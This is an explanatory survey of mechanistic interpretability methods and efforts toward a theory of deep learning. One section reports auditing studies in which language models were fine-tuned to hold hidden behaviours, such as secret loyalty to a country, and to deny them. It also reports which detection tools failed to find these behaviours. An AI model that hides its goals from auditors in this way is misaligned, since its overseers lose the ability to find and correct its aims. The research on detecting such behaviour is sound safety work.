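The main methods for understanding large models start from the trained weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder uses such features to imitate an MLP layer, so researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. An attribution graph is a diagram of these connections for a single prompt.

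*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model, using 30 million features. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which promoted the answer "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph alone describes only the substitute network, but this experiment changed the model itself, so it is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

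Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues measured how well the substitute works. When they replaced all the MLP layers in an 18-layer model with transcoder features, the new model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had selected prompts where the original was right but not very confident, so easy cases did not inflate the score. For each graph, they add back the substitute's errors on that graph's prompt, which makes the outputs match exactly but leaves those errors unexplained. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it.

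The graphs are also long. Even after pruning, the graph for one prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group related nodes by hand to get a diagram that a person can follow.

### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

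They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

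A person can simulate this circuit, and understanding another circuit led to a correct prediction. To tell whether a list is nested inside another list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. In a long list, the average should become too small. When the researchers tested long lists, the model did fail to close them properly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

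Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about one researcher-day. Their sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and they consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. For existing models, the researchers have early results from training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and translating between their activations. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) looks for sparse representations of existing weights, but Cao and colleagues consider that method's interpretability limited.

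Finding a small circuit for a chosen task does not show that most of a model's weights are understandable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore examined individual weights without choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To pass, the rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect while covering no more than half of the text. The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero MLP weights had rules that passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

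| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, ordinary | 0.4% |

Sparsity helps a lot, but most nonzero weights still have no such rule. Judging by these numbers, single weights seem to be the wrong thing to explain in an ordinary model. An exact formula for each weight would have the same drawback.

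### Splitting matrices into components

Parameter decomposition looks for better units within an ordinary model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix approximately as

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

where component c responds to inputs along v_c and writes its output along u_c. The sum over training examples in the convergence equation has the same form, with an error signal in place of u_c and a layer input in place of v_c. But that sum has one term per example, whereas parameter decomposition looks for a much smaller set of terms that the model uses again and again.

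A second network estimates which components matter for each token. The method then removes the others in many combinations, including those chosen to change the output the most, and trains the components to keep that change as small as possible. Without this test, two components that cancel each other out could both look unnecessary, because removing them together would have no effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 active components, of which an average token uses 205. One responds to the word "it", for example, and another to words such as "and", "or" and "but". When the researchers allowed up to eight times as many components, the method still used about the same number, which suggests that it does not produce ever narrower ones. They also changed how the model predicts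 emotions by editing components by hand.

The reconstruction is far from perfect. The original model's loss was 2.71, and partly or fully removing unneeded components raised it to between 2.84 and 3.02. The original had passed 3.02 after 8% of its training and 2.84 after 27%. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that, when used in a single layer of GPT-4, reduced the model to the level it had reached after 10% of its training. The decomposition also breaks under stronger attacks, which search for the most damaging removals. After 20 steps of searching, the model's text was still partly sensible, but after 160 steps it had little to do with the original's output.

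Cao and colleagues extended parameter decomposition to models with up to eight billion parameters, though they evaluated only one matrix in each. They tested whether a language model could pick out the one text that did not belong in a set whose other texts all activate the same component. For a matrix in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, it succeeded 62% of the time with their components and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with components from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

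### Replacing layers with polynomials

MLP layers also have closed-form approximations. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* derives the polynomial of any chosen degree that best matches a layer's output in the least-squares sense. For a single ReLU whose input z follows a standard bell curve, the best quadratic is approximately

0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z².

The polynomial explains about 97% of the variance in the neuron's output, but it fits less well for unusual inputs. At z = −3, the ReLU gives 0 and the polynomial gives 0.5.

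For whole networks, the paper reports that quadratic approximations explain over 95% of the variance in the outputs even at the end of training. Simpler polynomials worked better early in training than later, which fits other evidence that networks start simple and become more complex.

These polynomials are computed from the layer's finished weights, so they describe what the layer does but not where its weights came from. They can also be very long. An MLP with 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs has about 4.7 million weights, but a full quadratic for all its outputs has about 227 million squared and product terms. But a quadratic has eigenvectors, so researchers can look at the few input directions that matter most for a given output. The remaining variance could still matter for safety if it includes rare but important behavior.

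### Editing facts with a formula

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which uses a closed-form expression to change the weights of real language models. ROME treats the second matrix, W, of an MLP layer as an associative memory. A key k represents a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and Wk is the information that the layer retrieves for it.

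To replace that information with a new value v, ROME looks for the change in W that gives the right output for k and disturbs the outputs for ordinary text as little as possible. The solution is

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from a large sample of text. The inverse of C plays much the same role as the inverse in the ridge formula, steering the change away from directions that other keys use heavily.

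Suppose k = (1, 1) and C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ordinary keys are usually about three times as large in the first direction as in the second. The formula then multiplies the desired change by (0.1, 0.9). The key (1, 1) gets all of the change, the key (1, 0) gets 10% of it, and the key (0, 1) gets 90%. The edit protects the direction in which ordinary keys are larger, but it also changes the output for any subject whose key overlaps with (0, 1).

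The formula takes k and C from the trained model, and gradient descent has to find a value v that makes the model output the new fact. The formula therefore gives an explicit change to existing weights but doesn't explain how training produced them. Its successor MEMIT, also from 2022, spreads changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

Side effects limit what a successful edit proves. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact also changes the facts that follow from it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, should also place it in Italy. Editing methods often failed to make such changes consistently. When Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied many edits one after another with ROME and MEMIT, the models gradually forgot earlier edits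 and lost other abilities, then broke down abruptly. Later work traced some of ROME's sudden failures to its implementation. AlphaEdit (2024) restricts each edit to directions that a sample of existing knowledge does not use, which reduces the damage but does not ensure that the model draws the right conclusions from a new fact.

Editing a fact doesn't show where the model stored it either. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layers where a standard test located a fact did not predict where editing worked best. A formula can therefore control one answer even when the account of memory behind it is incomplete.

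### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

An explanation may sound convincing and still leave out something important. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes judging explanations more strictly, by whether they shorten a proof that the model performs well.

The test case was a one-layer transformer without MLPs that outputs the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. Someone who discovers that attention selects the largest number and the later matrices copy it to the output may only need to check that attention favors the larger number by a wide enough margin in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs, and that copying works for each of the 64 numbers.

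*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a checking program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. A more accurate explanation allows a higher bound, and a simpler one allows a faster check. The 2024 experiments gave preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs.

The main obstacle is the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. Suppose there are 100 unexplained terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If they are unrelated, they will mostly cancel and add up to less than 1 in size. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless someone can show that the terms cancel, and these allowances grow from one step to the next. The paper suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases, which would lose some of the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

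A weight formula could help here. If trained weights are close to Gromov's cosines, algebra covers the cosine part for every pair of inputs at once, and only the differences between the weights and the cosines need a numerical bound. Doing the same for a language model would first require a precise definition of correct behavior, which usually doesn't exist.

### Can any of these methods find a hidden goal?

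Auditors of AI systems want to know whether a model is hiding a goal or tendency. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and was trained further not to confess it. An AI investigator questions the model and succeeds if any of up to ten guesses at the behavior is right.

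With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding a tool that generates many varied texts for the model to complete raised the rate to 58.0%, the largest improvement from any tool. This tool uses only the model's outputs. Some tools that read or change activations helped with models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions, but sparse autoencoders helped little with any group of models. Steering the models toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

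*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models in its main test. The researchers chose these seven from 13 because the models reliably showed their planted behavior when prompted to, so the result may not hold for subtler cases.

Natural language autoencoders are a newer tool for reading activations. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic tested them on a model with a planted motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, an auditor with this tool identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other tools. However, the descriptions can be wrong. They sometimes mention text that the model never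 received, which is easy to check, but false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to detect.

Planted behaviors may also be unusually easy to detect. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent access to sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a similar tool that answers questions about activations. The agent had to predict whether editing a prompt would change a behavior that nobody had deliberately planted. With any of these tools, it predicted no better than it did from reading the conversation alone. The researchers suggest that narrow fine-tuning leaves concepts in the activations that stand out because they are unrelated to the prompt. When a behavior hasn't been planted, its cause is usually something in the prompt, and the tools' output includes that cause without showing that it produces the behavior.

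A weight formula would not make the search much easier. If an auditor had the documents that planted a behavior, reading them would probably reveal the behavior sooner than calculating their effect on billions of weights. Anthropic notes that in earlier versions of its test, auditors succeeded with interpretability tools by using them to find the relevant training data. Influence functions might also help find such data, though their estimates for large models remain hard to verify.

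Ruling out a hidden goal is harder than finding one. In AuditBench, the investigator knew that every model had a planted behavior and still failed in 42% of runs with the best tool. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. A compact proof could in principle cover every input, but in the 2024 experiments researchers proved only how accurately a one-layer transformer picks the largest number.

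## Is a transparent theory of deep learning within reach?

A theory of deep learning would cover many networks, whereas each weight formula or circuit diagram covers one kind of network or one trained model. It would start from what developers can write down (the architecture, the data, the loss and the training rule) and derive facts about the trained networks. It would have to be falsifiable by experiment and, to be transparent, simple enough for people to reason with.

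Researchers disagree about which facts a theory should explain. Pilanci wants to explain the individual weights, and he describes his wedge-product formulas as a step toward a "more transparent and foundational theory of deep learning". In his view, anyone who knows which training points define each neuron can reconstruct the whole network.

Other researchers would predict aggregate quantities instead of individual weights, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. In April 2026, Simon and 13 colleagues argued that a theory of this kind, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging.

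### What learning mechanics would describe

Simon and colleagues say that complexity, not opacity, makes neural networks hard to understand. Researchers know the exact rule that changes the weights, and they can record every weight, activation and gradient. But billions of weights affect one another, and nobody has a simple description of the data. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response by a researcher in the field, calls this the reverse of physics. Physicists usually found approximate laws first and deeper ones later, whereas deep learning researchers have the basic law but lack the approximations.

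Simon and colleagues want a theory of coarse statistics that leaves out most of the detail, since a theory as detailed as the network itself would be useless. The theory should follow from first principles, make quantitative predictions, and cover training, internal representations and final weights together. It should also be intuitive, useful and explicit about where it stops applying. The word2vec formula meets most of these requirements, but only for one small model.

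### Five lines of evidence

Part of the case that a transparent theory is within reach rests on networks whose training researchers can solve exactly, such as deep linear networks. Each of these networks leaves out something important. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified treatment exists for networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights.

Infinite-width limits provide further evidence. The earlier example of lazy training had n pairs of weights and an output divided by √n, so each weight barely moved in a wide network. If the output is divided by n instead, each weight must move by roughly half its starting size to raise the output by 1, however wide the network is. Infinitely wide networks can therefore learn features, and theorists can describe them by tracking the distribution of neurons.

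Simple laws also relate one measurement to another. The best known are scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data or the computation used. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, ten times the computation would multiply the loss by 0.79. No theory can yet predict the exponents reliably in realistic settings.

Another law concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction. Where the curvature is c, a gradient descent step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 15 multiplies it by −0.5, so the weights settle. A curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, so they swing more and more widely. The threshold is 2/η, or 20 here. In a 2021 experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, using all the data in every step. The sharpness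 rose to about 2/η and hovered there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

A law called neural collapse describes the last hidden layer of a classifier. Late in training, the activations for each class cluster tightly around their average, and the averages spread out evenly. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, and with ten, any two are about 96 degrees apart as seen from the center. The prediction is the same for animals and for handwritten digits, so it cannot explain how a network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

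Some laws for the weights follow from first principles. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the squared length of the neuron's input weights minus its squared output weight stays constant under gradient flow without weight decay. The finite steps used in real training break this law slightly, in ways theorists can predict.

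Theory can also separate the effects of different training settings. Stochastic gradient descent uses a random batch of examples in each step. If you double the batch size and the step size and halve the number of steps, training often follows almost the same path. For optimizers such as Adam, the step size should instead grow with the square root of the batch size, according to the corresponding theory.

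The last line of evidence is that different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures have produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Language models and vision models also seem to represent things more similarly as they improve, though Simon and colleagues note that this depends on how one measures similarity.

Researchers found most of these regularities in experiments, and theorists explained them afterwards or are still trying to. Many laws of physics began the same way, but a law is weaker evidence for a theory when theorists explained it afterwards than when they predicted it.

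### Physics and biology

A theory of sharpness and loss curves could not show that a model used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. Simon and colleagues accept this and propose a division of labor in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability is its biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals is its psychology.

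Theory could help interpretability research by testing its assumptions. A common assumption is that features correspond to directions in activation space. One test is the earlier formula, which gives how well a concept's direction agrees across contexts as a function of the data and the network's depth.

Interpretability researchers also tend to assume locality, meaning that a feature or circuit occupies a particular part of the model. The fact-editing experiments in the previous section are a reason not to take this for granted. Another assumption is sparsity, meaning that each feature matters for only a small share of inputs. A sparse autoencoder cannot test this fairly because its training rewards sparsity. A theory might instead derive from the data how sparse the features should be.

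The fourth assumption is compositionality, that networks build complex computations from simpler parts. *Position* (2025) argues that any theory of deep learning must include a version of it, called compositional sparsity. For a function of eight inputs with ten possible values each, a complete table of outputs has 100 million entries. If the function combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one remains, and each result also has ten possible values, seven tables with 100 entries each are enough. This helps explain why a deep network can represent such functions efficiently. *Position* acknowledges that researchers know much less about how training finds these representations.

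Interpretability research has also helped theorists. Researchers described induction heads and the periodic features in modular addition before theorists derived simplified versions of them.

### Decades of attempts

Researchers have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades, and skeptics reasonably ask why they should succeed now. The blog post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes one of the worst setbacks. In the mid-2010s, theorists mostly tried to prove generalization bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a network does on new examples than on its training data. These bounds usually depended on how rich a set of functions the network could learn.

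In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on random labels. The networks memorized CIFAR-10 perfectly, and one reached 95.2% training accuracy on ImageNet. The same networks, trained the same way on the correct labels, generalize well. The difference must therefore involve the data, so no generalization bound that ignores the data can explain it.

Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's successes are recent, that experiments are now quick, and that researchers have joined from physics, neuroscience and other fields. They add that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These are good reasons not to give up, but they do not show that the current approach is working.

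In a discussion under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, one commenter compared deep learning theory to physics before the Second World War, which had many of the right tools but could not yet fully explain the sun. The author replied that physicists of that time already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from. Deep learning theory has scaling laws, which resemble astronomers' statistical relationships between a star's mass and brightness, but only a rudimentary account of how training produces capable networks.

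### Learning rates that transfer

Theorists mostly study models far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of whole language models to take a long time, but they say "local theories" of single parts are already useful. One of their examples is data attribution based on the neural tangent kernel, which is a mixed success at best, since attribution methods score low for pretraining. Their strongest example is a method for choosing learning rates.

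The learning rate, or step size, strongly affects how well a model trains, but trying many values on a large model is too expensive. Developers would like to find the best value on a small model and reuse it on the large one. In ordinary setups this fails because the best value changes with layer width.

Suppose a hidden neuron has n inputs of size about 1 and is trained with Adam, which changes each weight by about the learning rate η at each step. For the current training example, these changes all push the neuron's sum in the same direction, so one step changes it by about nη. With η = 0.001, that is 0.1 for 100 inputs and 10 for 10,000. To keep the change the same at every width, the learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/n. The contributions of the random starting weights partly cancel, so those weights need to shrink only in proportion to 1/√n.

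Maximal Update Parameterization (μP), from Greg Yang's Tensor Programs work, sets rules of this kind for every layer. If the best learning rate is 0.008 for hidden layers 256 neurons wide, the rule gives 0.00025 for hidden layers 8,192 neurons wide. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2022), the best learning rate for ordinary transformers fell as they became wider, but with μP the best setting hardly changed.

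It is hard to establish how much this method has mattered to leading developers. In *Learning mechanics*, an interview published by Imbue, which funds the research, Simon says that developers used it a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Quick paper review*, the most detailed published criticism of the learning mechanics paper, calls μP the notable exception in a field with few practical results. It adds that such rules can also be derived by experiment or from a toy model. The reviewer also reports being told by engineers that academic theories of this kind were not useful for language models. Neither source cites records from a developer.

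The calculation above supports the reviewer's point about toy models. But Yang's framework also shows something that a toy calculation for one layer doesn't, which is that as networks become infinitely wide, every workable scaling either keeps the features frozen or lets them change during training. Because the framework describes infinite width, it does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at the widths developers use.

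Three days after publishing the review, the reviewer partly retracted it in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Yang's work turned out to build on earlier studies of how signals pass through random networks, so the reviewer now saw a tradition that had progressed steadily and made predictions that held up in practice. The reviewer remained unconvinced that a theory would explain which features a network learns.

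μP, theory's clearest practical success, helps little with that question. For a model trained with μP, theory predicts that the features will change during training and by roughly how much, but not which features will form. When a commenter said that μP seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, the reviewer largely agreed.

### Is it the wrong level of description?

Some critics accept that learning mechanics may succeed but doubt that it would describe what people care about. According to *Quick paper review*, learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm a particular network has learned, and it could not be a rigorous auditing tool. Two models, one with a hidden goal and one without, could have almost the same loss and sharpness. Simon and colleagues reply that people need all the levels of explanation, and that interpretability connects the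 physics to the psychology. That is a sensible plan, but it leaves auditing to interpretability.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram (2024) raises a more basic doubt. Some computations are irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they do is to run every step. Wolfram built very simple learning systems out of grids of rules and trained them with random mutations. They learned their tasks, but their inner workings looked complicated. He concludes that training picks up whatever processes happen to work, much as a builder might make a wall from stones lying nearby. If so, we should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of how a trained system works. Wolfram Media (2025), describing the book version, warns that the field may never have a simple unifying theory.

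He allows for exceptions, because every irreducible system contains pockets of regularity. The smooth training curves of large networks may be an example. But he doubts that such regularities reveal how a network processes information. Neural collapse supports this doubt, because it takes the same form whatever the training images show.

The rest of his argument is less convincing, because a system can look complicated and still have a short explanation, as the renamed addition tables in the section on modular addition do. Wolfram's pictures therefore don't show that his systems, let alone networks trained by gradient descent, are irreducible. A language model may need a very long explanation simply because it contains many unrelated facts.

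### A theory of data

Some researchers take Zhang's experiment as a sign that deep learning still lacks a theory of data. A commenter under *Quick paper review* argues that theorists now have sophisticated mathematics for the learning process but still cannot use it to explain leading language models, which hints that they should look at the data instead. The reviewer replies that data cannot be the whole explanation either, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of it.

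Simon and colleagues say that both theories are necessary, and the word2vec formula supports them. A theory of learning shows that only the matrix of word-pair statistics matters, and a theory of language has to explain why the main directions of that matrix correspond to topics such as government and geography.

No general theory of data exists yet. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* mentions single-index models as the closest thing to one. In these models, the correct output depends on the input only through one weighted sum, such as a single score that a bank calculates from a hundred facts about a loan applicant. Researchers can calculate how hard it is for a network to find the right sum, but these models don't capture a paragraph of text, which can't be reduced to one number.

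The same response suggests a demanding test of a theory, which is whether it can predict the exponent of a scaling law before anyone measures it. The exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training method, so a theory that got it right would probably have the main ingredients right. Such a theory might also settle whether a smooth loss curve is really the sum of many small S-shaped steps, like those in deep linear networks, with each step marking a newly learned ability.

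### Singular learning theory

The main rival to learning mechanics in AI safety research is singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. AXRP's episode *31* (2024), a podcast interview with Daniel Murfet, introduces it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to include deep networks. Bayesian learning assigns each possible setting of the weights a probability, based on how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand, rather than following a path through the weights. Other things being equal, a solution that occupies more of the space of possible weights therefore has a higher total probability.

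Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and its output ab should be 0. The squared error is below 0.0001 for 5.6% of all settings, because only one of the weights has to be small. If the error were a² + b² instead, both weights would have to be small, and only 0.008% of settings would qualify. The learning coefficient r measures how quickly this share shrinks as the permitted error does. It is ½ in the first case and 1 in the second. A regular model with d parameters has r = d/2, but redundant weights can make it much lower.

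With n training examples, Bayesian learning approximately favors the region of weights with the lowest value of

nL + r·ln n,

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose that a simple solution has L = 0.11 and r = 5, and a more complex one has L = 0.10 and r = 25. The simple solution wins up to about 20,000 examples, and the complex one wins after that. The theory therefore predicts sudden switches between solutions, called phase transitions.

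A jump in the estimated learning coefficient during training might mark when a new circuit forms. This prediction about the model's contents is indirect, because the coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights, which isn't enough to determine what the circuit computes.

Commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* disagreed about whether the theory applies to ordinary training. A defender of the theory wrote that it shows very large models need not generalize badly under Bayesian learning, but does not explain why networks trained by gradient descent generalize. The defender expects the two processes to turn out to be closely related. Another commenter objected that the formula drops terms that become negligible only with enough data, and guessed that networks often generalize well before that point. The defender replied that physicists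 routinely use such approximations successfully, and that only experiments can show where they hold.

*The paper that killed deep learning theory* credits singular learning theory with recognizing that many different sets of weights can compute the same function, which older theories missed. Simon and colleagues think the theory's supporters share their goal but use different tools.

### What if AI gets there first?

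AI systems may work out a theory of deep learning before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that overseeing AI will require a theory people can read. *Quick paper review* calls this their weakest reply, largely because its author doubts that current theory is useful. Such partnerships already exist. Poggio (2026), for example, credits the draft of *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* to himself "with Gemini (and ChatGPT)".

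AI systems now produce new mathematics, some of it with little human guidance, which makes the prediction about partnership seem less likely to hold. Developing a theory of deep learning is a different kind of task, because someone has to decide which simplifications to make and what is worth predicting. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but testing whether a real network satisfies them takes experiments. Experiments on small networks take little compute, though, and AI systems can run them too, so this difference may not keep humans necessary for long.

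The reply's point about oversight is more convincing, but it depends on people being able to understand what the AI finds. A computer can check every step of a million-line proof, but at 50 lines per page the proof would fill 20,000 pages, too many for a person to follow.

A machine-found theory of deep learning could likewise be correct and useful to engineers long before anyone understood it. Relying on such a theory for oversight would replace one system that people cannot understand with another. One could test whether the theory is transparent by asking people to use it, without an AI's help, to predict the outcome of a new training run.
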